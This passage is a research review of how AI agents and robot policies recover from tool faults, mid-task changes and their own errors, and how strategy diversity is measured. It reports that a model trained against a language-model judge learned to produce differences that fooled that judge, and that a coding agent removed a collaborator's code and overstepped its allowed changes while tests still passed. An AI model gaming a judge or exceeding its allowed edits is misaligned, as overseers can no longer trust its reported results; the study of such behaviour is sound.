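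The 10-step limit works only if a sound plan makes recorded progress at least once every 10 steps. If one stage of a task takes 15 steps without a recorded change, the agent will interrupt every plan before it can finish. A longer limit would avoid these false alarms but leave the agent stuck for longer when a plan has failed.

Returning to a checkpoint is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere. When the agent can't go back, a new prompt has to start from whatever situation the old one left behind, and the experiment doesn't show how well switching works in that case.

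Xu and colleagues also used language models that were old for a 2026 study: GPT-4, LLaMA-2, and a version of LLaMA-2 adapted for this kind of task. With the full method, LLaMA-2 averaged 0.39 and the adapted version averaged 0.41. Newer models may stall less often or change their approach without help from an archive.

In a pilot test on following directions through buildings, the gain was much smaller. Xu and colleagues left a navigation policy unchanged and let a policy from a separate archive take over briefly after a stall. Success rose from 35.2% to 37.3%, about 39 more successes in 1,839 episodes, and the average final distance from the goal fell slightly. This suggests the idea can transfer to another task, but switching did not prevent most failures.

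### When to stop and think

Instead of switching to a stored plan, an agent can make a new one, but planning takes time and may replace a good plan with a worse one. According to *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026), an agent should plan only when the benefit outweighs the combined drawbacks of computation, delay and the instability that comes from changing plans too often. The benefit is the expected value of continuing with a new plan minus that of continuing with the old one.

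The first experiment tested a language model that planned at fixed intervals in two environments, a search through a partly hidden network and Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Planning at intermediate intervals worked better than planning at every step or never. In the network, the agent that planned at every step backtracked the most. Commitment to a plan similarly helped agents in Tileworld, but in this experiment the environment waited while the agent planned, so lost time can't explain the result.

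Telling the model to plan only when necessary was unreliable because it often planned constantly or not at all. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model on 1,024 examples of play in which a larger model had planned at varying intervals. They then trained it with reinforcement learning that penalized longer plans. The trained model scored 0.387 in Crafter, slightly above the 0.379 of a model almost nine times its size, and produced 85% fewer tokens.

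Reinforcement learning also improved how the model managed its plans. According to another language model used as a judge, the share of plans it completed rose from 16% to 20%, and the share it appropriately dropped for a new one rose from 35% to 41%. Without the examples, an agent that could plan did worse after reinforcement learning than one trained only to act.

Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained a separate policy to choose between acting immediately and planning. To act immediately, the agent uses a group of four neural networks trained on examples of only some tasks. To plan, it searches for a route at one of three depths. Each step the agent takes adds a penalty of 1, and each step of search depth adds 0.5.

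The choosing policy takes as input how uncertain the quick networks are, how far away the goal is and what it chose last time, along with a short history of these observations. It doesn't observe the environment directly, because it might then fail in unfamiliar situations as the quick networks do. On all five navigation and movement tasks, it reached the goal at a lower average cost than any fixed choice. In a box-pushing puzzle, where one bad move can make the task impossible, its average cost was 24.3, compared with 44.7 for the best fixed choice.

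The uncertainty score alone wasn't enough to decide when to switch. When Labiosa and Hanna removed the history, the cost of the box puzzle rose to 110.7, probably because the policy no longer had the information it needed to track progress. Removing the uncertainty score instead raised the cost to 73.9. History would matter even more if a familiar-looking route were blocked out of sight, since the networks might all favor that route with high confidence.

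The search used a perfect model of the environment, which few real agents have. The agent also had to finish each plan before it could choose again. If a door closed halfway through a long plan, the agent would still carry out the remaining steps, even if they all required going through it.

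## How well do current agents recover when a path is blocked?

Agents succeed much less often when something changes partway through a task, whether they use large or small models. The main exception is a brief, clearly signalled fault in a familiar procedure, which the best models of late 2026 handle well. Most detailed research on improving recovery uses small or older models, so its figures may not hold for the leading ones.

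### Nine ways for a tool to fail

If a test breaks tools at random, luck can look like good judgement. An agent that retries blindly does well when the fault happens to clear, and an agent that sensibly changes tools does badly when the new tool happens to fail too. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, therefore decided in advance what would work in each episode:

| Scenario | What the test software blocks | Right response |
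|---|---|---|
| Retrying works | Nothing permanently | Try again |
| Switching is required | One of several equivalent tools, for the whole episode | Use another tool |
| Nothing works | Every tool that could complete the task | Stop and hand over to a person |

Each call to an unblocked tool also has a 40% chance of triggering one of nine kinds of random fault. Six kinds prevent the call from running and produce an error message: a timeout, a limit on requests, a server error, a garbled response, a refused login and a change in the format the tool expects. With the other three, the call runs normally but the data it returns is missing, out of date or slightly wrong, and the agent gets no warning. The software allows at most five random faults in an episode and two in a row on the same tool.

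At this rate, a ten-call task would avoid random faults only about once in 165 attempts. Chen and colleagues intended the rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how often real tools fail. The simulation is lenient in one respect, because an agent can repeat a failed payment without risk of paying twice.

The experiment tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, which covered customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, and calling software functions over several turns. Success rates fell in 69 of the 70 comparisons. The exception was a rise of six points on a set of only 50 tasks, which could easily be chance. The table shows success rates in percent on the largest group of ordinary retail requests and on the function-calling tasks.

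| Model | Retail, no faults | Retail, faults | Functions, no faults | Functions, faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.9 | 25.2 | 31.5 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0 | 41.9 | 26.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.2 | 49.1 | 39.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.7 | 58.8 | 59.5 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.0 | 54.1 | 50.0 | 29.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 72.7 | 43.8 | 77.5 | 38.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 71.0 | 61.3 | 81.5 | 54.5 |

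Qwen3-4B had the largest drop of all, 46.7 points on the retail tasks. The seven models score between 67% and 74% on these tasks without faults, but between 25% and 61% with them. A developer who tested only with working tools would therefore have little basis for choosing between them. None of the seven is among the strongest models of late 2026, and DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024.

### A memory and a course of training

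Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on the retail tasks. One of them, Bayesian Tool Memory, is a block of text in the agent's prompt. It lists which tools can stand in for one another and gives rules for recovery, such as retrying at least once and handing over to a person only when the alternatives have run out. It also estimates, for each tool and each kind of error, how often an episode still ends in success:

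estimated recovery rate = α / (α + β)

Here α is the number of episodes that succeeded after the error and β the number that failed, each including any starting value. With an α of 6 and a β of 2, the estimate is 75%, and one more failure lowers it to 67%. The estimate describes whole episodes, so it doesn't measure how likely the next retry is to work. A low figure may mean only that the tasks that use the tool are hard.

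Most of the benefit came from the list of alternatives and the rules. On the full set of 1,339 retail tasks, the 4B model succeeded 23.2% of the time under faults. The recovery estimates alone raised this to 24.9%, the list and rules to 33.7%, and all three together to 37.8%. Updating the estimates after every test episode raised it to 41.6%, but those updates depend on the benchmark's record of whether each episode succeeded, which an agent may never have in ordinary use.

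The other remedy was reinforcement learning on tasks with faults. The model made 16 attempts at each training task, half of them with working tools. A completed task earned a reward of up to 1, with deductions for long episodes and repeated calls. A failed task earned up to 0.3 for the required actions the model did complete. Training began with episodes in which retrying worked, then added some that required switching, and finally some in which nothing worked. The memory stayed in the prompt throughout, because without it the model recovered too rarely for training to reinforce the behaviour.

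Training also needed a penalty for moving away from the original model. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the model began repeating itself within 30 iterations, which resembles the strategy collapse described earlier but is more extreme. The agent gets no reward for correctly giving up, because the underlying benchmarks count only completed tasks. For the same reason, the final test excludes the scenario in which nothing works, so the results cover only retrying and switching.

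The table shows success rates in percent on 402 retail tasks not used in training. In the last column, the agent has five extra tools that give it other ways to reach the same information, such as finding a product by name instead of by number.

| Version | No faults | Faults, original tools | Faults, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| 4B with memory | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
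| 4B with training | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
| 4B with both | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |
| 8B model | 58.3 | 33.3 | 39.4 |
| 8B with memory | 57.2 | 39.3 | 41.2 |
| 8B with training | 56.8 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| 8B with both | 59.4 | 41.4 | 44.6 |

Adding text to the prompt helped the 4B model more than training did, and combining the two helped most. Even with both, faults cut the model's success rate by more than a third from its normal level. The 8B model started out stronger and gained about eight points from the combination, compared with nearly 21 for the 4B model, so a leading model might gain even less.

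Adding the extra tools raised the untrained 4B model's score from 20.1% to 31.9%, nearly twice the gain from training, and this result deserves more attention than the paper gives it. The comparison is rough because the software may block different tools in the two settings. Still, a designer who can add another way to look up an order may gain more by adding it than by training the agent to cope without it.

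The memory and the training also helped with different faults. After server errors, the memory raised the 4B model's success rate from 6.2% to 31.2%, and adding training raised it by less than four more percentage points. A list of alternatives is little use to an agent that doesn't know anything has gone wrong. When a tool returned wrong data without warning, the memory lowered success from 33.8% to 29.2%, while adding training raised it to 39.8%.

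Two episodes illustrate how the untrained model tended to give up after an error. In the first, a customer wanted to change an address, exchange an item and cancel another order. The untrained model did the first two jobs, got an error while looking up the last order, and immediately passed the customer to a person. The trained model hit a request limit early in the same task, retried immediately and finished all three jobs. In the second episode, the trained model couldn't open an order, so it listed all the customer's orders and found what it needed there. The untrained model gave up after its first call failed, although it could have looked the customer up by email. The two models encountered different errors, so these episodes aren't a fair comparison.

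### How little carried over

An agent that has learned to recover in general should also recover outside retail. The table gives the 4B model's success rates (%) under faults in three other domains. The model was trained only on retail tasks, but the memory contained information about the new domain.

| Version | Airline | Functions | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30.7 | 13.5 | 19.3 |
| Retail training | 33.4 | 15.0 | 20.2 |
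| Memory for the domain | 36.6 | 16.5 | 21.1 |
| Both | 39.7 | 18.5 | 21.9 |

Training raised scores by 6.3 points on new retail tasks, but by only 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on function calling (three more tasks out of 200). In telecom, the gain was one task out of 114. Each trained model comes from a single training run, so even the airline gain could be smaller in a second run. The model probably learned something general about not giving up, but most of what it learned seems specific to retail.

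### Faults that the strongest models already handle

Advice about recovery can also do harm. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) asked agents to read files, create an issue and write a report in a working installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, and injected faults as they worked. Agents that tried to finish too early received either advice listing the remaining steps or a neutral message offering one more turn.

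GPT-4o mini completed the full task in 65.7% of runs with the neutral message and 57.4% with the advice. In 20 pairs of runs, only the agent with the neutral message succeeded. Each of these pairs involved a request limit that lasted one or five seconds, and the advised agent made no further attempt and reported that it couldn't finish. The advice ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if any step remained blocked. This instruction may have prompted the agent to stop, but Gupta did not isolate its effect. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 showed no clear difference between the two messages. These three models date from 2024 and 2025, but in a separate experiment the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol also did worse with advice in 17 of 215 pairs of runs and better in none.

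In later tests with a revised recovery system, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable case that Gupta observed, with or without advice. However, the surrounding software helped by carrying out part of the recovery automatically, and the prompt supplied the exact text to write. The result therefore shows that the best models can get through a short interruption in a procedure they already know, but not that they can find a different plan.

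### When the code or the request changes

Strong models do far worse when the task changes while they are working on it. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent work on a software repository, saved its full state partway through, and ran two continuations from that point. In one, nothing changed. In the other, a colleague edited the code, a tool's interface changed, the user revised the goal, or something similar occurred. Every change mattered to the task but left at least one way to complete it.

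| System | Success, no change | Success after a change | Share of unchanged successes that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 12.6% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | 12.1% | 25.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20.5% | 8.0% | 34.6% |

All 17 systems in the study did worse after a change. Systems that were better at coding completed more of the changed tasks, but they did not keep a larger share of their successes. Kimi K2.6 solved less than a third as many unchanged tasks as GPT-6 Astra but kept a slightly larger share of its successes.

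Part of the gap comes from stricter marking. After a change, an agent must also preserve other people's valid work and, where relevant, recheck the current state before relying on it. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the original tests but failed because it edited the code without rechecking the updated information and changed more than it was allowed to. No system succeeded in both continuations when the change was a new tool or session interface, or when it was out-of-date evidence. Strict checks may partly explain these zero scores, but other failures would cause problems for any colleague. In one task, an agent fixing the original problem removed a new interface that a collaborator had added to the code, and all 39 original tests still passed.

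More computation hardly helped. On the five systems that the researchers examined further, raising the limit from 4 million to 16 million tokens after the change added less than 0.3 points to the success rate in both continuations. Telling the agent that something had changed, showing it the current state, and deleting the conversation from before the change together added 6.0 to 8.7 points. The deletion contributed most in four of the five systems, which fits the earlier evidence that failed attempts in a model's context can lead it to repeat the same mistake. Even with all three aids, the systems succeeded only 11% to 18% of the time.

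Web agents also struggle when the user changes the request. In *DynaRev*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 181 tasks in which the user adds or replaces a requirement partway through. For example, someone looking for a daytime flight might decide that an overnight one is acceptable if the daytime flights cost over $150 more. The revision arrives when the agent reaches a milestone, such as seeing the first search results, because a fixed delay would reach agents at different stages of the task.

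| Model | Every requirement met | Average share of requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 43.1% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.5% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 39.2% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.5% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28.2% | 60% |

Soon after a revision, all five models followed it about two-thirds of the time. Their low overall success doesn't show that the revisions caused the failures, because delivering requirements during the task had mixed effects. Some tasks had ten or more requirements and would have been hard however the requirements were delivered. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also the judge, so its narrow lead over Gemini is weak evidence that it performed better.

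Rewriting the instructions into one up-to-date request, while leaving the browser where it was, helped here. Resetting the browser made results worse. Together with the coding results, this suggests that an agent should discard out-of-date text when plans change but keep the work it has already done.

### Getting back to where things were right

Sometimes the agent itself has made the mess. An agent that operates a computer by mouse and keyboard may close the wrong window or overwrite a file, and must then repair the damage before any plan can work. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested whether such agents can return to an earlier good state. Their procedure has five steps:

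1. Record the agent completing a task, then replay the same actions three times. Keep the recording only if every replay succeeds, which shows that the computer responds consistently.
2. Choose a moment in the recording as the target, and bring the computer to that point.
3. Tell a copy of the same model to lead the task off course, usually for one step in the short tests and for up to five in the long ones. Keep the case only if the benchmark's checker confirms a failure.
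4. Give the agent a limited number of steps to recover.
5. Replay the rest of the original successful actions from wherever the agent ends up.

Recovery counts only if the replay completes the task and the agent's final screenshot almost exactly matches the target. Both checks are needed because a screen can look right when something underneath has changed, such as a setting in a hidden file, and a replay can succeed even when the screen is wrong. In a sample of cases where the two checks disagreed, the combined check matched human judgments 81% of the time, compared with 61% for the screenshot alone and 39% for the replay alone.

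The table shows how often agents returned to the target without being told to. Their only information was the original task and what had happened so far.

| Steps allowed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B | EvoCUA-32B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.98% | 17.85% | 12.04% | 0.86% | 7.26% |
| 4 | 13.34% | 6.30% | 7.29% | 2.00% | 7.81% |
| 5 | 8.76% | 5.81% | 6.12% | 0.86% | 12.31% |
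| 10 | 6.37% | 5.15% | 5.29% | 1.44% | 7.82% |

These rates are low, but they probably understate how often agents rescue a task. An agent that opens the wrong menu can close it and carry on, or reach the goal another way, without stopping at the target. By its tenth step, a competent agent may be well past the target, so replaying the old actions would fail. This would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears to get worse with more time.

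Explicitly telling the agents to go back raised their success rate by an average of 17.86 points across the Linux and Windows tests. Bang and colleagues conclude that the ability is latent, meaning that the agents can often undo a mistake but don't do so unless told. But the instruction also included a picture of the state to restore and, in most versions, some history. The agents therefore didn't have to notice that something was wrong or work out how far back to go, which may be the hardest parts of recovering.

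Three general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B, gained most from the instruction. Two models trained specifically to operate computers, EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, gained less. Bang and colleagues suggest that extensive training on recordings of smooth, successful runs may weaken a model's ability to recover. This is plausible because such recordings contain few mistakes to undo.

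But the evidence for this explanation is thin. The five models differ in size, design and training data, and the specialist models don't behave alike. With the explicit instruction, UI-TARS recovered in 27% to 32% of the short Linux tests, depending on its settings, while EvoCUA never exceeded 5%. EvoCUA did better on Windows, recovering in 14% to 20% of tests. A proper test would compare one model before and after training on successful runs without setbacks.

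Finally, Bang and colleagues had another language model monitor ordinary tasks and call for a recovery attempt when it detected an error. The benefit was small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.3% to 71.8% and Qwen3.5-9B from 38.8% to 41.6%, while UI-TARS fell from 17.3% to 15.7% and EvoCUA from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each figure comes from only two runs, so some of these differences may be noise. But the pattern makes sense, because an agent that is bad at undoing mistakes can make things worse by trying. All five models tested are now well behind the leading ones.

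### Robots that look again and still miss

Robots can fail in the same ways, and they have less time to compute a response. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 robot policies on simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket, with 20 kinds of change during execution. These include moving the can, putting an obstacle in the way, shifting the camera, dropping video frames and disturbing the arm. The average success rate fell by 26.5 percentage points. The most resilient policy, LingBot-VA, fell from 98.5% to 81.8%, while OpenVLA-OFT had the largest drop, from 97.1% to 64.6%.

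Success rates fell much more when the robot had to do something different. Cosmos Policy normally succeeded 97.5% of the time, and 95.8% of the time when the software reworded its instructions, but only 45.6% of the time on the group of changes that includes moved objects and blocked paths. In some preliminary trials, policies still made grasping motions after the researchers had removed the object.

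Using new camera images more often did not consistently help robots recover. These policies plan a short sequence of movements at a time and carry out some or all of it before using a new image. The researchers tested five policies on five kinds of change that required a new plan, and varied how much of each sequence the policies completed. Average success was 21.6% when they completed the whole sequence, 24.1% when they used a new image halfway through, and 19.2% when they used one after an eighth of it. FastWAM and Cosmos Policy benefited from more frequent images, while Anchor-Align did better with longer sequences. Seeing a change does little to help a policy that hasn't learned how to respond. After the target object moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 5.4% of the time with live images and never with frozen ones.

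The researchers also compared simple reactions to a change. Pausing raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies, perhaps because some disturbances pass by themselves, but lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by 16 points. Replaying movements from an undisturbed run lowered success for every policy by 17 to 41 points, as one would expect if the movements no longer fit the scene. Returning the arm to its earlier position made little difference to four policies but sharply lowered the fifth's success.

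A robot policy called π0.5 did much worse when it faced two changes together than when it faced either one alone. It succeeded 70% of the time with one change in place from the start and 84% of the time with another that arrived during the task. With both, it succeeded 12% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the two changes caused failures independently.

Training on changed scenes helped, mostly when an obstacle blocked the robot's path. The researchers gave π0.5 ten demonstrations on each of eight tasks, covering five kinds of change, and then tested it on other tasks with the same kinds of change. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. With obstacles in the path, it rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. The gain was 7 points when the object had moved and 2 points when its destination had moved. A few demonstrations can evidently teach a robot to go around an obstacle, provided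 the designer anticipates obstacles.

### An adviser for the robot

A language model can often identify why a robot is failing, but it is too slow to steer the arm itself. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves the movements to the robot's own policy and adds a language-model agent that every so often checks recent images and a table of commanded and actual motion. The agent then describes the problem and a correction in words, for example that the hand is drifting left and should push slightly to the right.

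An ordinary robot policy can't use a remark about drift because it has learned to follow task instructions, not corrections. When the researchers added the remark to the instruction, success under a random drift fell from 42% to 16%. They then trained the part of the policy that produces movements to use the remark. If the policy plans a movement *a* and the agent estimates the drift as δ, the training target is *a* − δ. In half the examples, they replaced the remark with one about an invented drift and changed the target to match. The same scene then appears with different remarks and different correct movements, so the policy has to use the remark to produce the correct movement.

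With Claude Opus 5.5 as the adviser, success on the simulated tabletop tasks rose from 9% to 87% under a constant drift and from 42% to 84% under a random one. When the drift reversed partway through an episode, success rose from 9% to 71% after the researchers added a sentence to the agent's prompt saying that the drift might change. False alarms lowered success from 96% to 89% when there was no drift. GPT-6 Astra did almost as well when it controlled the robot alone, but it took a median of 2.1 minutes per success and about 1.2 million tokens per episode, compared with 55 seconds and 8,000 tokens for the system with the adviser.

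These results are for strong, recent language models, but correcting a drift means returning to the same plan, not switching to another. RoboThink covers a case closer to switching, in which the user says "the milk, not the butter" after the robot has started. Given the corrected task at that stage, the policy completed it only 7% of the time, because it had never learned to begin from the middle of another task. When the researchers made the robot first run its own commands backwards with its gripper open, success rose to 91%. A second policy, with no extra training, went from 20% to 100%.

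Running backwards returns the arm to a familiar position but does not restore the rest of the scene. In tests that combined a random drift with changes to the scene during the episode, the adviser raised success from 4% to only 20%.

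## Why is this ability hard to measure?

An agent that succeeds after its usual route closes may have noticed the closure and switched, or it may have been taking the other route anyway. An agent that fails may have had no other plan, or may have had one and not used it. A success rate can't separate these cases. To tell them apart, a tester first has to decide what counts as a different plan.

### When are two plans really different?

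Researchers use several yardsticks, and each has a blind spot.

| Yardstick | What counts as different | A case that fools it |
|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | Spreading choices over many actions | An idle footballer moves at random while the team plays its usual attack |
| States a classifier can tell apart | Visiting recognisably different states | Two routes use the left and right pavements of one bridge |
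| Distance between states | Visiting states that are far apart | A bridge and a tunnel run side by side, but a flood closes only the tunnel |
| Descriptor cells | Falling in different cells of an archive | Two gaits keep a foot down 49% and 51% of the time, either side of a boundary |
| Response to training | Reacting differently to updates on other answers | Adding a third answer splits two that had counted as one strategy |
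| Method named by a language model | Getting a different label | A solution that gives up on algebra and switches to geometry counts only as geometry |

The footballer example comes from *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023), which also compares five optimal routes across a small grid. Two ran close to the diagonal and a third followed the edge. Measures based on actions could rate the two diagonal routes as no more alike than a diagonal route and the edge route. Measures based on which squares the agent visits can't distinguish neighbouring routes from routes on opposite sides of the grid if the routes share no squares. Fu and colleagues prefer to measure how far apart the visited states are. One such measure gave 5.7 for the two diagonal routes and 11.3 for a diagonal route and the edge route. This matches the intuition that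 the diagonal routes are more alike, but the distance between two routes is a poor guide to whether the same event would block both.

Noise also affects which descriptor cell a solution lands in. A gait near a boundary may land in one cell on its first test and in a neighbouring cell on its second. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) therefore scores each stored solution by how likely it is to land in the cell that matches its average behaviour.

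A less obvious weakness of the definition that Huang and colleagues base on training updates is that the number of strategies depends on which answers the researchers happen to examine. Answers share a strategy only if they have exactly the same close neighbours. Positively coupled answers count as close if their couplings with every answer under study differ by at most 5% of the largest coupling. Suppose three answers have gradients in the same direction, with lengths of 1.00, 1.04 and 1.08. The second is close to both of the others, but the first and third are not close to each other. All three have different neighbours, so they count as three strategies. Without the third answer, the first two would count as one strategy.

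### Asking a language model to name the method

A language model can ignore differences in wording and group solutions by method, which is closer to what a person would do. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, using 80 pairs of correct maths solutions. Two people judged each pair and agreed on 80% of them. The language model matched the final human labels on 85%. It was dependable on the 64 pairs where the two people had agreed, with only two errors, but it got ten of the 16 disputed pairs wrong, which is no better than guessing.

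Even so, it did much better than measures based on wording. On those measures, light rewording made two solutions with the same approach look more different than two with different approaches. When Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for varied wording, the average number of approaches in 16 correct answers fell from 1.96 to 1.52, compared with 1.76 after ordinary GRPO.

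Rewarding a model for the variety that a language model judge detected made that judge's count unreliable. The training judge's count of approaches fell by 18%, while an independent judge's count fell by 38%. The trained model had learned to produce differences that the training judge counted as separate approaches. Testers therefore need a judge that was not used in training.

The number of different solutions a judge counts also depends on its instructions. Lee and colleagues count two solutions as different if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, set-up or viewpoint. The judge in *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) is told to separate solutions only if their overall strategies are completely distinct. The grouping also depends on the text the judge reads. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) found that short summaries gave more stable groups than full solutions or keywords. The details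 in full solutions distracted the judge, and keywords left out too much.

Judges agree fairly well on some tasks but less well on others. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each grouped solutions to 123 competition problems, and their agreement score was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In *Learning How to Cube* (2026), two human experts sorted 50 reasoning traces by the main heuristic each trace used, and their agreement was only 0.37 on a similar scale.

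The instructions in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* also tell the judge to describe only the last approach when a solution includes several. This is reasonable for counting strategies, but it makes switching harder to study because it leaves out the evidence that the model abandoned one approach for another.

Once a judge has labelled the strategies, researchers can measure how evenly a model uses them. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compute an effective number of strategies from each strategy's share *q* of the valid correct answers:

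N = exp(−Σ q log q)

Four equally common strategies give an N of 4. If one strategy has 97% of the answers and the other three have 1% each, N is only 1.18. N is more informative than overall entropy, which also includes variation among wrong answers and in how the model writes out a single strategy. In all 12 comparisons that Yu and colleagues report, the model's choice of tokens was more random in failed answers than in successful ones. One training method reduced entropy almost to zero, yet a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it went from solving 36% of the problems in a standard maths test to solving 71%.

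But N can also mislead when conditions change. An agent that always takes the bridge when it is open and the ferry when the bridge is shut has an N of 1 in ordinary conditions. It appears to have only one plan, even though it switches plans when the bridge shuts, as a designer would want.

It is more useful to count two plans as different only if some change would stop one and leave the other working. A tester can run both plans under the same list of changes and compare where they fail. In a test of a bridge closure, two routes over that bridge count as one plan, while a route over the bridge and a route through a tunnel count as two. The result depends on the list of changes, but anyone can read the list and object to it.

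### Does a larger repertoire mean better recovery?

Research on quality-diversity search usually scores a whole archive instead of comparing pairs of plans. Coverage is the number of filled cells, or the share of cells that are filled. The QD-score adds up the quality of the plans in those cells. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the formula:

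QD-score = Σ (fᵢ − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

Here fᵢ is the performance of plan i, and the worst and best values put every plan on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose returns at the river run from 0 to 10, and compare two archives:

| Archive | Coverage | QD-score | Best return, bridge open | Best return, bridge shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bridge plan worth 10, one ferry plan worth 9 | 2 cells | 1.9 | 10 | 9 |
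| Ten bridge plans worth 9 each | 10 cells | 9.0 | 9 | 0 |

The second archive has five times the coverage and almost five times the QD-score, but none of its plans work when the bridge closes. Adding more bridge plans or improving the existing ones would raise its QD-score without helping the agent recover.

The scale can also distort the score. If researchers set the ends of the scale to the worst and best values in the archive, the first archive's two plans score 1 and 0, for a total of 1. Adding a plan that returns nothing changes the scores to 1, 0.9 and 0, which raises the total to 1.9. Researchers can avoid this by fixing both ends of the scale in advance.

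Some search methods don't use a grid, so they can get a high QD-score by storing many similar, high-performing solutions. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) places every method's solutions on a common grid before scoring them. This makes the comparison fairer, but what counts as variety still depends on the descriptors that define the grid.

Luck inflates these scores too, because a cell keeps whichever plan scored best when tested. Suppose 1,000 equally good gaits compete for a cell, each is tested once, and the test noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 metres per second. The winner's recorded speed will be about 0.16 metres per second too high on average. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) measures this inflation by retesting the stored plans, rebuilding the archive from the new results and reporting the fraction of the QD-score that is lost.

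Testing the plans again in the same environment doesn't show whether they would still work after a change. AutoQD counts the policies that keep most of their performance after a change, which is more informative, but an agent also has to find one of those policies. For each change, testers could report both the return of the best stored plan and the return of the plan the agent chooses. The first measures the quality of the repertoire, and the difference between the two is the return lost by choosing a worse plan.

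### Having a plan, noticing, choosing and luck

The agent with an entropy bonus described earlier took the bridge on 73% of trips and the ferry on 27%, whatever the conditions. Because it doesn't detect closures, its score depends on which route the tester closes. It succeeds 73% of the time and looks robust if the tester closes only the ferry, but succeeds 27% of the time and looks brittle if the tester closes only the bridge.

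Closing each of two routes in turn exposes an agent that ignores closures, because it can average at most 50% success, however it divides its trips. With three routes, closing one at a time is a weaker test, because such an agent can average 67%. Leaving only one route open at a time lowers that to 33%. A score well above this baseline shows that the agent is responding to the conditions.

The tester can then find out where failures come from by giving the agent progressively more help. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time when all routes are open, and gets these results when only the ferry is running:

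| What the tester tells the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| Its usual route is closed | 50% |
| The ferry is open | 80% |

Telling the agent about the closure raises its success rate by 20 points, which suggests that it often fails to notice the closure on its own. Naming the open route adds another 30 points, so the agent also has trouble choosing a route. The remaining failures may come from carrying out the ferry plan badly or from the ferry itself. To find out which, the tester can train another agent to use only the ferry. If that agent also succeeds 80% of the time, the ferry itself probably causes the remaining failures.

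A message can change an agent's behavior apart from the information it carries, so the comparison needs a control message of similar length with no useful information. The agent may also work out a new plan when it hears about the ferry, instead of recalling one. This matters to a researcher who claims that diversity training taught the agent that plan, though not to someone who only wants to cross the river.

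The tester should start every version from the same saved state and must run each one many times. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 50%, the tester needs about 90 runs of each version. With 20 runs, random variation could easily hide the difference.

Bench2Robust removes one source of luck by specifying in advance whether retrying, switching or stopping is the right response. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that the error that ends a task may not be the one that caused the failure. An agent may pick the wrong tool and then fill in its fields incorrectly, which looks like a problem with the fields. The benchmark's scoring program uses fixed rules rather than a language model to trace the failure back to the earliest stage that went wrong.

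In some tests, the agent must also report whether a failed call is worth repeating, which tests its diagnosis separately from its next move. Repeating the call is usually worthwhile after a timeout but not after a permission refusal. However, each test covers a single tool call, so it can't show whether an agent that diagnoses the problem correctly then completes a long task another way.

### Plans that appear only on request

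Bang and colleagues found that the computer-operating agents they tested often recovered when told to go back but rarely did so unprompted. The same gap makes it harder to count an agent's plans, because the count depends on how the tester asks.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave four language models 80 competition maths problems. Asked for one solution, the models got between 95% and 100% of the problems right. Asked for several distinct solutions to each, they produced these totals:

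| Source | Distinct valid strategies | Share of the human strategies found |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions from a maths community | 217 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 184 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 152 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 46% |

Asking for one solution to each problem could have revealed at most 80 of each model's strategies. But asking for several can also change how well a model performs. Claude solved eight problems only when asked for one solution, and one problem only when asked for several.

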